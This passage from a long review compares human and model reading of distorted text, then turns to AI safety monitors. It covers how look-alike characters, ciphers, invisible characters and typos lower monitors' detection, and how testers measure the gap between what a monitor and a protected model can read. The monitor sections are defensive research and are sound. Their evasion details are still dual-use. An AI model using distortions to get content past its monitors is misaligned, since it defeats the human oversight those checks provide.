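Even so, such letters slow people down when they read whole sentences. In *Reading sentences of words with rotated letters*, Blythe, Juhasz and colleagues (2019) tracked the eye movements of 28 people reading sentences in which every letter was rotated but in its usual place.

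| Rotation of each letter | Time per sentence | Compared with upright | Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 s | – | 15.1 |
| 30°, all anticlockwise | 4.0 s | 1.1 times | 17.0 |
| 30°, all clockwise | 4.0 s | 1.1 times | 17.1 |
| 30°, alternating directions | 4.5 s | 1.3 times | 18.9 |
| 60°, all anticlockwise | 5.9 s | 1.7 times | 23.2 |
| 60°, all clockwise | 6.5 s | 1.9 times | 24.0 |
| 60°, alternating directions | 11.0 s | 3.2 times | 37.6 |

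Earlier studies of single words had suggested that rotations below about 40 or 45 degrees do not impair reading, but in this study even 30 degrees slowed reading by 14 percent. Alternating the direction of rotation slowed it far more, although each letter was still equally far from upright. The extra delay must come from the changed angles between neighbouring letters. Readers may be used to how letters look side by side, or may be able to correct a uniform tilt for a whole word at once.

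Rotation also slowed readers more on rare words than on common ones. Each sentence contained either a common word or a rare one in the same place, such as *potato* or *turnip*. When all the letters leaned anticlockwise, readers spent 185 milliseconds longer on the rare word. When the letters leaned in alternating directions, the difference was 463 milliseconds. If readers mentally straightened the letters before identifying the word, rotation should have delayed both words equally.

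### Text that people can read and models cannot

Zhang and colleagues made two sets of images for *Visible Yet Unreadable*. For the first, they took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half and joined halves of different characters. For the second, they split 100 eight-letter English words into two halves and printed one half in red over the other in green. Ten people, all native speakers of the language they read, identified every item.

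Nine models from 2025 or earlier almost always failed on the idioms. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 5.2 percent exactly right, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 5.0 percent. These scores came from the most favourable of three prompts. With the others, the same models scored between 0 and 1.5 percent. GPT-5 did best on the English words, with about 20 percent right. The models never recognised *hardware* but got *keyboard* right in 56 percent of attempts, while people found the words that were difficult for the models no harder than the easy ones.

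The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused together", although they lay on top of each other. Also, idioms are fixed phrases, so a native speaker who recognises two characters can often guess the rest. But the models had presumably learned these idioms too, and stating in the prompt that the picture showed an idiom did not consistently help.

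Much stronger models have since come out and may do better on these images, but the newer models that İncidelen and colleagues tested still failed to read shaded phrases beneath outlined ones.

### Copying the page or correcting it

A vision-language model can also correct a corrupted word that it was asked to copy, writing *problem* for *prbolem*. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5 percent of the characters on each page in one of three ways. They scrambled the inner letters of some words (*sdanartd* for *standard*), replaced letters with look-alikes (*stsndord*), or replaced whole words with random letters (*xkpmewqi*).

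Fifteen systems then transcribed the pages. The table shows how many more errors per 100 English words six of them made on the altered pages than on the unaltered ones.

| System | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tesseract | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| MinerU 2.5 Pro | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
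| InternVL 3.5 4B | 6.9 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Tesseract is a traditional text-recognition program that relies little on predicting likely words. MinerU is a vision-language model specialised in documents, and the other four are general-purpose. Most of the general-purpose models lost much more accuracy than Tesseract, but Gemini 3 Flash lost the least of all, so a strong language model can still copy faithfully. The figures for random letters are lower partly because this method altered only about 4 percent of words, compared with 7 or 8 percent for the other methods.

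Only some of these errors were corrections. Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled words and found that GPT-5.4 mini had restored the original word in 24 percent of its errors, and olmOCR, another document specialist, in 59 percent. Tesseract and Gemini 3 Flash restored none. These percentages are shares of the errors, although the paper sometimes presents them as shares of all scrambled words. olmOCR got about 5 percent of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored only about 3 percent of all scrambled words.

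The researchers also highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL 4B to read it. The model restored 4.9 percent of scrambled words and 6.0 percent of words with look-alike letters, but none of the words replaced by random strings, which give no clue to the original. It restored up to a tenth of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

To find out when this happens, Lee and colleagues compared the model's internal values for each scrambled word with those for the intact word. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model corrected, 19 were in the quarter whose last-layer values had changed least. They conclude that the model corrects a word when the corruption barely changes its internal representation. But the last layer prepares the answer, so its values should be similar whenever the model is about to give the same answer. The similarity may result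 from the correction rather than cause it.

Most of the models lost more accuracy in Korean than in English. In Chinese, look-alike characters did about as much harm as random ones, perhaps because both kinds of replacement were real characters. An instruction to copy everything exactly and correct nothing eliminated roughly 30 to 50 percent of the additional errors that two Qwen models made in English.

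### Misspelled signs

Models correct misspellings much more often when the surroundings suggest the intended word. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 generated images of misspelled signs and labels in matching scenes, such as the word *ieopard* in a picture about leopards. The researchers asked the models to return only the text inside a red outline. On average, the models gave the conventional spelling in 26 percent of cases, from 8 percent for a small Gemini 3.1 model to 59 percent for InternVL3 38B. These rates are high because the researchers designed the images to mislead.

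The table shows the average results by type of change. Only *ieopard* comes from the benchmark, and the other examples apply the same kinds of change to *leopard*.

| Change | Example | Corrected | Copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking letter | *ieopard* | 42% | 53% |
| One letter split into two, or two merged | *leoparcl* | 39% | 50% |
| Letter doubled | *leoopard* | 33% | 61% |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | *le0pard* | 28% | 67% |
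| Letter missing | *lepard* | 18% | 77% |
| Different letter added | *leospard* | 18% | 77% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | *loepard* | 16% | 75% |
| Other letter replaced | *leogard* | 12% | 80% |

Some of these results resemble human reading. Models corrected doubled letters almost twice as often as other added letters, much as the students Adelman and Trifonova tested overlooked an added letter more often when the word already contained it. Models also read look-alike letters as the originals more often than they did other replacements. But the results show no clear transposed-letter effect, since the difference between swapped and replaced letters (16 and 12 percent) is within the margin of error.

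When the change was between a lowercase *l* and *i*, which look similar, the models returned the conventional word 60 percent of the time. The rate may be this high partly because the models sometimes mistook one letter for the other instead of correcting the spelling.

To measure the effect of the scene, Cheng and colleagues covered everything outside the red outline with grey. GPT-5.2's correction rate fell from 30 to 11 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 12 to 3 percent. In a separate test, they placed identical patches of text in two different scenes. Eleven models corrected an average of 11 percent of the words when the scene suggested the conventional word, and 7 percent when it presented the text as an identifier to be copied. But covering the scene in this second test made two Qwen models correct more words, so removing context does not reliably reduce correction.

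Blurring the text raised the average correction rate from 26 to 37 percent. A reader should rely more on context when the letters are unclear, so this increase is reasonable, but the failures on clear text are harder to justify.

Longer words were also corrected more often. The rate rose from 14 percent for words of four or five letters to 45 percent for those of ten or more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the type of corruption was different. Scrambling all the inner letters disturbs a long word more than a short one, while a single typing error leaves most of a long word intact.

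### Right about the meaning, wrong about the page

People also read past misspellings, and the result can look the same as a model's correction. Someone who reads *ieopard* as *leopard* has understood the sign, and so has a model that returns *leopard*. But the model was asked to report the letters on the sign, so its answer is wrong. Copying the exact letters matters when they carry information, as in a product code, a legal document or a misspelled company name that reveals a fraud.

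A corrected transcript also hides the corruption in the original, so anyone who sees only the transcript will judge a cleaner text than the one on the page. This is harmless when the correction is right and only the meaning matters. But when the correction is wrong, the transcript contains a fluent error that nobody can detect without the image.

It is hard to tell whether a model's correction is silent in the human sense, because the output doesn't show whether the model detected the error. Lee and colleagues argue that their model did, since it directed more attention to altered words on average, but most of those words were ones it did not restore. The written reasoning of one Qwen model tested by Cheng and colleagues is better evidence that a model can detect an error and correct it deliberately. The model repeated the printed word *uher*, questioned it, and then answered *usher*.

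More time to think can therefore have opposite effects on people and models. In the experiment by Romero-Ortells and colleagues, people were less likely to mistake *CHOLOCATE* for a correct word when they had longer to look at it. Two smaller Qwen models corrected signs far more often in their reasoning versions than in their ordinary ones (38 against 19 percent, and 44 against 28 percent), though the largest Qwen model showed no such difference. The versions were trained separately, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a person with more time can look at the letters again, while a model may use the extra reasoning to infer the intended wording.

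### Models that take all their text as pictures

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokenizer with SeeTok, a method that draws the text as a picture and feeds it to an existing vision-language model. The model divides the picture into small squares and merges them in groups of four. Each group serves as one token and covers as much English text as 4.4 ordinary tokens. Swapping two letters changes only a small part of the picture.

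If similar shapes produce similar representations, a corrupted sentence should stay closer to the original in SeeTok than in a model that reads tokens. Xing and colleagues give similarity scores for six sentences:

| Change | Part of the corrupted sentence | Text tokens | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | *Teh mornnig sun* | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Typing errors | *She siped her coffee sloowly* | 0.68 | 0.92 |
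| Internal scrambling | *Huamn mnid deos not raed* | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Internal scrambling | *the olny iprmoetnt tihng* | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Words changed or moved | *golden patterns the on ground* | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words changed or moved | *the rich people warmth and* | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The picture scores are higher in every case, but they don't show that the model understood the corrupted text. The last sentence originally described someone "savoring the rich aroma and warmth", and the changes destroyed much of its meaning. It still scored 0.86, almost as high as the scrambled sentences, which are still easy to read. The scores seem to reflect appearance more than meaning. The comparison doesn't include scores for unrelated sentences, which would show how much similarity any two pictures of text have.

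Performance on exam questions is more direct evidence. Typing errors, look-alike letters and changed words all reduced SeeTok's accuracy on MMLU less than they reduced the accuracy of the same model reading tokens. However, SeeTok was also less accurate on clean text, at 53 percent compared with 62 percent, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching the 25 percent expected from guessing.

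Reading words as images hardly helped with anagrams. SeeTok solved 12.5 percent of fully scrambled single words, and the token-based model solved 10.9 percent. GPT-4, a far stronger model, could restore whole scrambled sentences from tokens, so general ability and context probably matter more for unscrambling than whether a model reads text as an image.

A model may also be able to copy a request from an image but carry it out less well than it would from ordinary text. Before Xing and colleagues trained their model on instructions in picture form, it transcribed text well, but its MMLU score fell from 62 to 32 percent when the questions were given as images. Training on 658,000 examples raised the score to 53 percent.

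### Pages designed for people only

Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tried to design pages that people could read but machines could not, to stop students from pasting screenshots of assignments into chatbots. They varied the spacing and darkness of the letters and added stripes or visual noise. They then interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology about how readable the results were.

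According to the interviews, a design has to preserve the structure of the letters, let the eye follow a line of text, and keep enough contrast between the text and its background. All four experts found diagonal stripes unreadable, and one explained that they "break up the letterforms". They accepted vertical stripes and moderate variation in the darkness of the letters.

These are expert opinions, not measurements of reading speed or comprehension. The main test of the system used slanted stripes, which the experts had rejected, so Tesseract's complete failure on those pages does not show that a page can be comfortable for people to read and unreadable to machines. Salaun and colleagues tested three text-extraction programs but did not show the pages directly to a general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini.

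Poor transcription did not always prevent understanding either. On nine university assignments, the program EasyOCR had a character error rate of 56 percent. ChatGPT received these transcripts without the images and still earned 78 percent of the marks, compared with 94 percent when the transcripts came from clean pages.

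## What a monitor must be able to read

A single robustness score can't show whether a monitor can understand everything that the protected model or the user can. The monitor may read one kind of distortion well and another badly, or handle a few errors but not many.

### Measuring the comprehension gap

The comprehension gap therefore has to be measured separately for each distortion at each strength. The gap is the share of distorted texts that the protected model understands and the monitor does not, and strength is the share of the text that the distortion changes.

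A tester can measure it in four steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless texts on the same topics, and make a distorted copy of each.
2. Give the clean and distorted versions to the protected model and the monitor in separate sessions. Leave out any text that either of them fails to understand in its clean form.
3. Ask both to restate each distorted text in normal spelling, and compare their answers with the clean original. This scores recovery of the meaning.
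4. Record separately whether the monitor judged each version harmful.

Suppose that 200 distorted texts, half of them harmful, gave the following results. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Monitor understands | Monitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model understands | 140 | 30 |
| Protected model does not | 10 | 20 |

The protected model understood 30 texts that the monitor did not, so the gap is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Comparing totals would understate the gap. The protected model understood 170 texts (85 percent) and the monitor 150 (75 percent), a difference of only 10 points, because the ten texts that only the monitor understood cancel out ten of the 30 dangerous ones.

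Of the 170 texts that the protected model understood, 85 were harmful. The monitor passed 19 of these, including 12 that it had not understood and 7 that it had. Better reading could prevent at most the 12 errors on texts it had not understood. The other 7 are errors of judgement, and if the monitor also passed 5 of them in their clean form, the distortion explains only 2. A test that recorded only verdicts would show 19 missed texts, but not whether the monitor's reading or its judgement needed fixing.

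Testers should repeat the measurement at several strengths of distortion. The gap between the two readers is probably largest at intermediate strengths, because both will usually understand a lightly distorted text and neither will understand a ruined one.

They also need distorted texts that still mean the same as the originals. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes software that applies 68 kinds of change one at a time, so that different studies can use identical distortions. A language model compared the altered texts with their originals, and edit distance confirmed that the text had changed. The model accepted an average of 67 percent of the changes designed to preserve meaning and 15 percent of those designed to alter it. However, it gave low scores to changes to individual characters that don't stop people from reading the text. Because a language model has its own weaknesses as a judge,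 a test of what users can read needs human readers.

Comparing each text with its own distorted copy also matters, because average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Tran found that swapping easily confused words left several models' average accuracy almost unchanged. Each model changed about fifty answers, but the new errors and accidental corrections cancelled out.

Finally, testers have to distort the harmless texts as well as the harmful ones. Shill and Nandi (2026) showed this in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, using nine detectors of AI-written text. When they added invisible characters only to the machine-written texts, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.75 to almost 1. When they also added the characters to the human texts, it fell to 0.58. The detector had mostly responded to the distortion, which the one-sided test made look like an improvement.

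### Altered Chinese characters

Wang and colleagues measured how altered writing affects monitoring in *SinoGlyphBench*. They used 12 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor 980 Chinese posts from existing collections. Of the four possible labels, hostile and abusive counted as harmful, while benign and too unclear to judge counted as harmless.

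The researchers altered characters by splitting them into their visible parts or by using look-alike parts from other scripts. Two annotators then saw 572 altered characters without context and identified the original in 99.13 percent of their responses. The figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only alterations that they could recognise themselves. The test also used single characters, so it doesn't measure how easily someone reads a whole post.

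Across 176,916 comparisons between an altered post and its original, the share of harmful posts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless posts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. When the models had judged the original correctly, they also judged the altered version correctly 75.7 percent of the time.

Accuracy on the four labels fell by only 5 points, from about 50 to 45 percent, but many more decisions changed. Roughly 12 in every 100 went from right to wrong, and 7 went from wrong to right. Accuracy was low even on the original posts, partly because the labels are debatable. Two annotators who labelled the posts independently had an agreement score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The changes in decisions between original and altered posts are therefore more informative than the accuracy.

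Wang and colleagues also marked the key words that determine each post's label, such as an insult, and altered them separately from the background.

| Altered part | Accuracy lost | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the key words hurt the models' performance more than altering the background, and the number of altered characters explained little of the difference. Altering both raised the share of missed harmful posts by 12.5 points, compared with an average of about 3 points when only one was altered. But the models still lost nearly a fifth of their correct decisions when only the background was altered and every insult was intact, so a monitor that restores only sensitive words would not solve the problem.

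Showing models the posts as images helped with one kind of alteration and hurt with the other. The next table gives the share of correct decisions that models kept on a smaller set of 157 posts. The warning told the model that the text might be deliberately disguised.

| Input | Characters split into parts | Look-alike parts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with a warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
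| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with a warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Look-alikes were harder to read than the other kind in text but easier in images, which preserve the familiar shapes. The image figures cover only the ten models that accept images, so small differences between the text and image figures mean little. On average, the warning added at most 1.5 points, though it helped some models more. When look-alikes replaced parts of both the key words and the background in text, the warning raised GPT-5.5's share from 66.7 to 76.8 percent.

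Each model also had to transcribe the post and restore the intended message before judging it. The models made their first error in transcription in 25 percent of cases, in restoration in 12 percent and in judgement in 33 percent. These shares depend on how strictly one scores the first two steps, and the models would have made many of the judgement errors on clean posts too.

About 45 percent of the answers had the right label, but only 30 percent were right at all three steps. So in roughly 15 percent of cases, a model chose the right label despite misreading the post or failing to restore it, which makes a correct label poor evidence that a monitor has understood a text.

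*SinoGlyphBench* compares monitors with people, so it applies most directly to text that people will read. The study did not test whether the protected model could read the altered characters that the monitor could not, so it does not show a comprehension gap for text sent to the model.

### Who bears the false alarms

When most messages are harmless, a small rise in error rates affects many more harmless messages than harmful ones. If 1 percent of 100,000 distorted messages were harmful, then at the rates above a monitor would miss 61 more harmful messages than if the text were clean (6.1 percent of 1,000) and wrongly flag about 4,650 more harmless ones (4.7 percent of 99,000). That is about 76 extra false alarms for every extra miss. The real number of extra false alarms may be lower, because the harmless posts in the study came from collections of offensive material and were probably harder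 to judge than everyday messages.

Most people who send distorted text are not hiding anything. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. False alarms triggered by unusual writing would mainly affect poor spellers, people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as harmful.

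There is little direct evidence on how often safety monitors wrongly flag such writers, but related systems treat groups unequally. Shill and Nandi cite research in which detectors mislabeled more than 60 percent of a set of English essays by non-native writers as AI-written. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on non-standard dialects of English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English, while another missed harmful ones. Comparisons with ordinary typing errors suggested that the filters were responding to the dialects and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

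Monitors make many errors even on undistorted text. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models acting as moderators wrongly flagged an average of 33 percent of harmless items. Four specialised monitors raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed 34.5 and 50.2 percent of the harmful items. Making a monitor less sensitive to strange spelling could similarly reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more harmful items.

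### Unread or unenforced

A monitor may pass a harmful distorted text because it couldn't decipher it, or because it deciphered it and still judged it safe. The first failure calls for better reading and the second for better training in judgement. Many monitors answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so a tester can't tell which failure occurred by asking them to restate the text.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for the content inside two such monitors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics and distorted each in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers and encodings, two reordered letters or words, and five made surface changes to the characters.

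The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on clean prompts to tell harmful ones from harmless ones by the monitor's internal values. They then applied it to the distorted prompts without retraining, because a retrained probe might have succeeded by learning superficial differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. If the original probe still worked, the monitor had presumably recovered some of the content.

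At first, the probe seemed to find the content for 17 of the 19 distortions in one monitor and 12 in the other. These numbers were implausibly high. The general-purpose models underlying the two monitors could decode only 7 and 5 of the distortions when asked to, so at least 10 and 7 of the apparent successes had to be false. Zhang and colleagues removed them with four controls:

1. The harmful prompts were longer (86 characters on average, against 74), and the distortions preserved this difference, so the probe could have been detecting length. Requiring it to beat chance among prompts of similar length left 6 and 7 distortions.
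2. The probe then had to score clearly higher than it did on distortions that the underlying model could not decode at all. This left 4 in each monitor.
3. The probe had seen the clean version of every prompt, so it might have recognised individual prompts instead of harmful content. Training it on half of the prompts and testing it on distorted versions of the other half left 3 and 4. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.
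4. Each distorted prompt came with a sentence saying that it was encoded, and a monitor might react to that sentence. In one case, the monitor blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts with the sentence attached, but only 25 of 100 distorted harmful ones. Excluding this case left 3 in each monitor.

In the most striking early result, one monitor seemed to recover 77 of 100 harmful prompts written in a cipher and then pass them all. That result did not hold up, because the monitor's underlying model could not decode the cipher.

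One of the three distortions left for each monitor changed only the order of whole words and served as a comparison. Another added invisible characters. The monitors blocked most of the harmful prompts distorted this way, but one monitor passed about 8% and the other about 7% even though the probe found the content. For look-alike characters, the figures were 3% and 4%, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The experiment also doesn't prove that the monitors failed to use content available to them. The information was present in their internal values, but the part that produces the verdict may not have had access to it.

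Neither monitor blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts written in a cipher. Zhang and colleagues classify these cases as unmeasured, because the monitors may still have been able to read the prompts. Their probe detects content only if the monitor represents it in a simple form at one of the places examined, so it could have missed the content. The researchers also didn't test a protected model, so the experiment does not measure the comprehension gap for ciphers.

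The monitors seldom blocked a prompt without some sign that they had recovered its content. For the distortions that survived the controls, this happened at most once in 100 prompts, which suggests that the monitors were not simply reacting to strange-looking text. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the count used the probe's most lenient setting and prompts the probe had already seen. With a stricter setting and unseen prompts, the count rose to between 7 and 26.

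### Cleaning the text before judging it

Unicode normalisation, which replaces unusual versions of characters with standard ones, is the easiest remedy. Shill and Nandi tested it on their nine detectors of AI-written text. Their software deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a list of 47 pairs, and applied a standard normalisation procedure. It restored 97 percent of the texts with invisible characters exactly. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5 percent of the human texts containing such characters as AI-written, and this fell to 1 percent. For texts with look-alikes, detection rates returned to 86 to 104 percent of normal.

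Cleaning the text more thoroughly gave worse results. Unicode's full list of look-alikes reversed 98 percent of the substitutions, compared with 62 percent for the short list, but detection did not recover. Four of the nine detectors also raised more false alarms on undistorted human writing. Normalisation takes almost no computing time, but it can turn superscripts into ordinary characters and delete the invisible characters that Farsi needs. If only the monitor receives the cleaned copy, these errors at least stay out of the text that the protected model answers.

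Developers should probably not normalise the monitor's training data as well. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning texts during use was an effective defence, but cleaning the training texts removed distorted examples the detector could have learned from.

Normalisation does not correct misspelled or scrambled words made of ordinary letters. A second model can restore these words before the monitor judges the text, but it has to find them first. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), which covers informal spelling in 17 languages, reports that finding them limits the whole process. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system for encoded text, DecipherGuard, which corrected many of a monitor's failures by decoding prompts before classifying them.

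Restoring the text requires running another model, which has its own comprehension gap. If that model can't read a distortion, the monitor gains nothing, and if it restores the text incorrectly, the monitor evaluates a fluent text that differs from the actual message. Checking both the original and the restored version reduces this risk but gives every harmless message two chances to trigger a false alarm.

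### Training on noisy text and changing the input

Training on corrupted text can make a model more robust without harming its performance on clean text. Tao and colleagues further trained Qwen 2.5 7B to judge whether noisy film reviews were positive. Its accuracy improved by 5, 6 and 19 percent at noise rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and its accuracy on clean reviews did not change. In the Korean experiments with KOTOX, a classifier trained on disguised sentences likewise recovered most of its lost performance.

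However, the benefit depends on the kind of noise. When Tao and colleagues trained a sentence-embedding model on character errors, the model improved only on character errors. Training on a mixture of noise types protected it against more kinds of noise. A monitor trained on noisy text may therefore still fail on a distortion that its developers did not think of.

Noise training made each language model more robust, but it also widened the spread between their responses to character errors from 4.9 to about 12 percent. Developers who train a monitor and a protected model separately could therefore improve both and still leave texts that only the protected model understands, so they have to measure the gap between the two again after training.

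Reading characters or bytes instead of tokens avoids some of the trouble with broken tokens. Tao and colleagues gave four embedding models the same additional training and tested them on text with 10 percent of characters wrong. The model that reads characters kept 70 percent of its performance, while the three that read tokens kept 49 to 55 percent. But the byte-level language models described earlier needed more computation and did not consistently outperform token-based ones.

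Image input helped with look-alike characters in *SinoGlyphBench*, and a monitor that reads images never receives invisible characters. But rendering and reading an image takes more computation than reading text and introduces recognition errors. Some encodings also look as meaningless in an image as in text. Image input is therefore better suited to checking what users will see than what a text model receives.

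### A monitor as capable as the protected model

A more capable monitor should be able to decode more of what the protected model can. In *SinoGlyphBench*, the small GPT-5.4 mini kept 48 percent of its correct decisions when look-alikes replaced parts of characters throughout the text, while GPT-5.5 kept 67 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 92 percent. The 25-point gap between the two larger models shows that strong models can still differ considerably in how well they read altered text.

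Using a second copy of the protected model as the monitor would remove most of this difference. But the system would have to process roughly twice as much text with its most expensive model, and the copy might share the original's errors of judgement. Developers usually choose smaller monitors to save time and money. However, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are some models for which no much faster monitor can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

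### Reading the protected model's internal values

A classifier can instead use the internal values that the protected model has already computed. It then depends on that model's tokens and the way it rebuilds words, so it doesn't need to decode the text separately. Such values can even indicate whether the reading succeeded, since Busigin and Pinter's probe used them to predict whether a model would recover a split word.

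In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of this kind, called SIREN. It selects the internal units that best distinguish harmful from harmless text and combines them across all of a model's layers. On seven standard tests, its best version had an average F1 score of 86.7, compared with 83.4 for the best specialised monitor. It needed about a quarter of the computation and had only 14 million trained parameters on a model of 4 billion. Jiao and colleagues did not test SIREN on encoded text, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

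Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* that probes detected more than 99 percent of harmful enciphered prompts in models trained to use ciphers, including prompts in ciphers the probes had not been trained on.

A classifier can fail on text that the protected model understands. David and colleagues trained a probe on the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4 percent of malicious ones, but only 85.4 percent after the researchers added about three ordinary typos to each prompt. In a separate check, a language model judged that such errors left the user's intention unchanged in 94.6 percent of cases.

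The probe failed because it used the values at a single token. A typing error changes the values sharply where it occurs, but the effect falls below 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and applied the probe to the values there. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on prompts with errors reduced it only to 3.7 points.

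Combining values from the whole message also worked when the errors were close together, but less well when they were spread throughout. With an error in every second word, a classifier that averaged over all the tokens lost 16.8 points, while the best alternatives lost about 3.8. SIREN also averages over tokens, so it may share this weakness.

Unfamiliar material was a larger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues tested five such classifiers on datasets they had left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99 percent to between 77 and 81 percent, even without added errors. The classifiers are also limited to whoever runs the protected model, because no one else can read its internal values. A company that uses another developer's model through an online service has to rely on a separate monitor or on whatever checks that developer provides.
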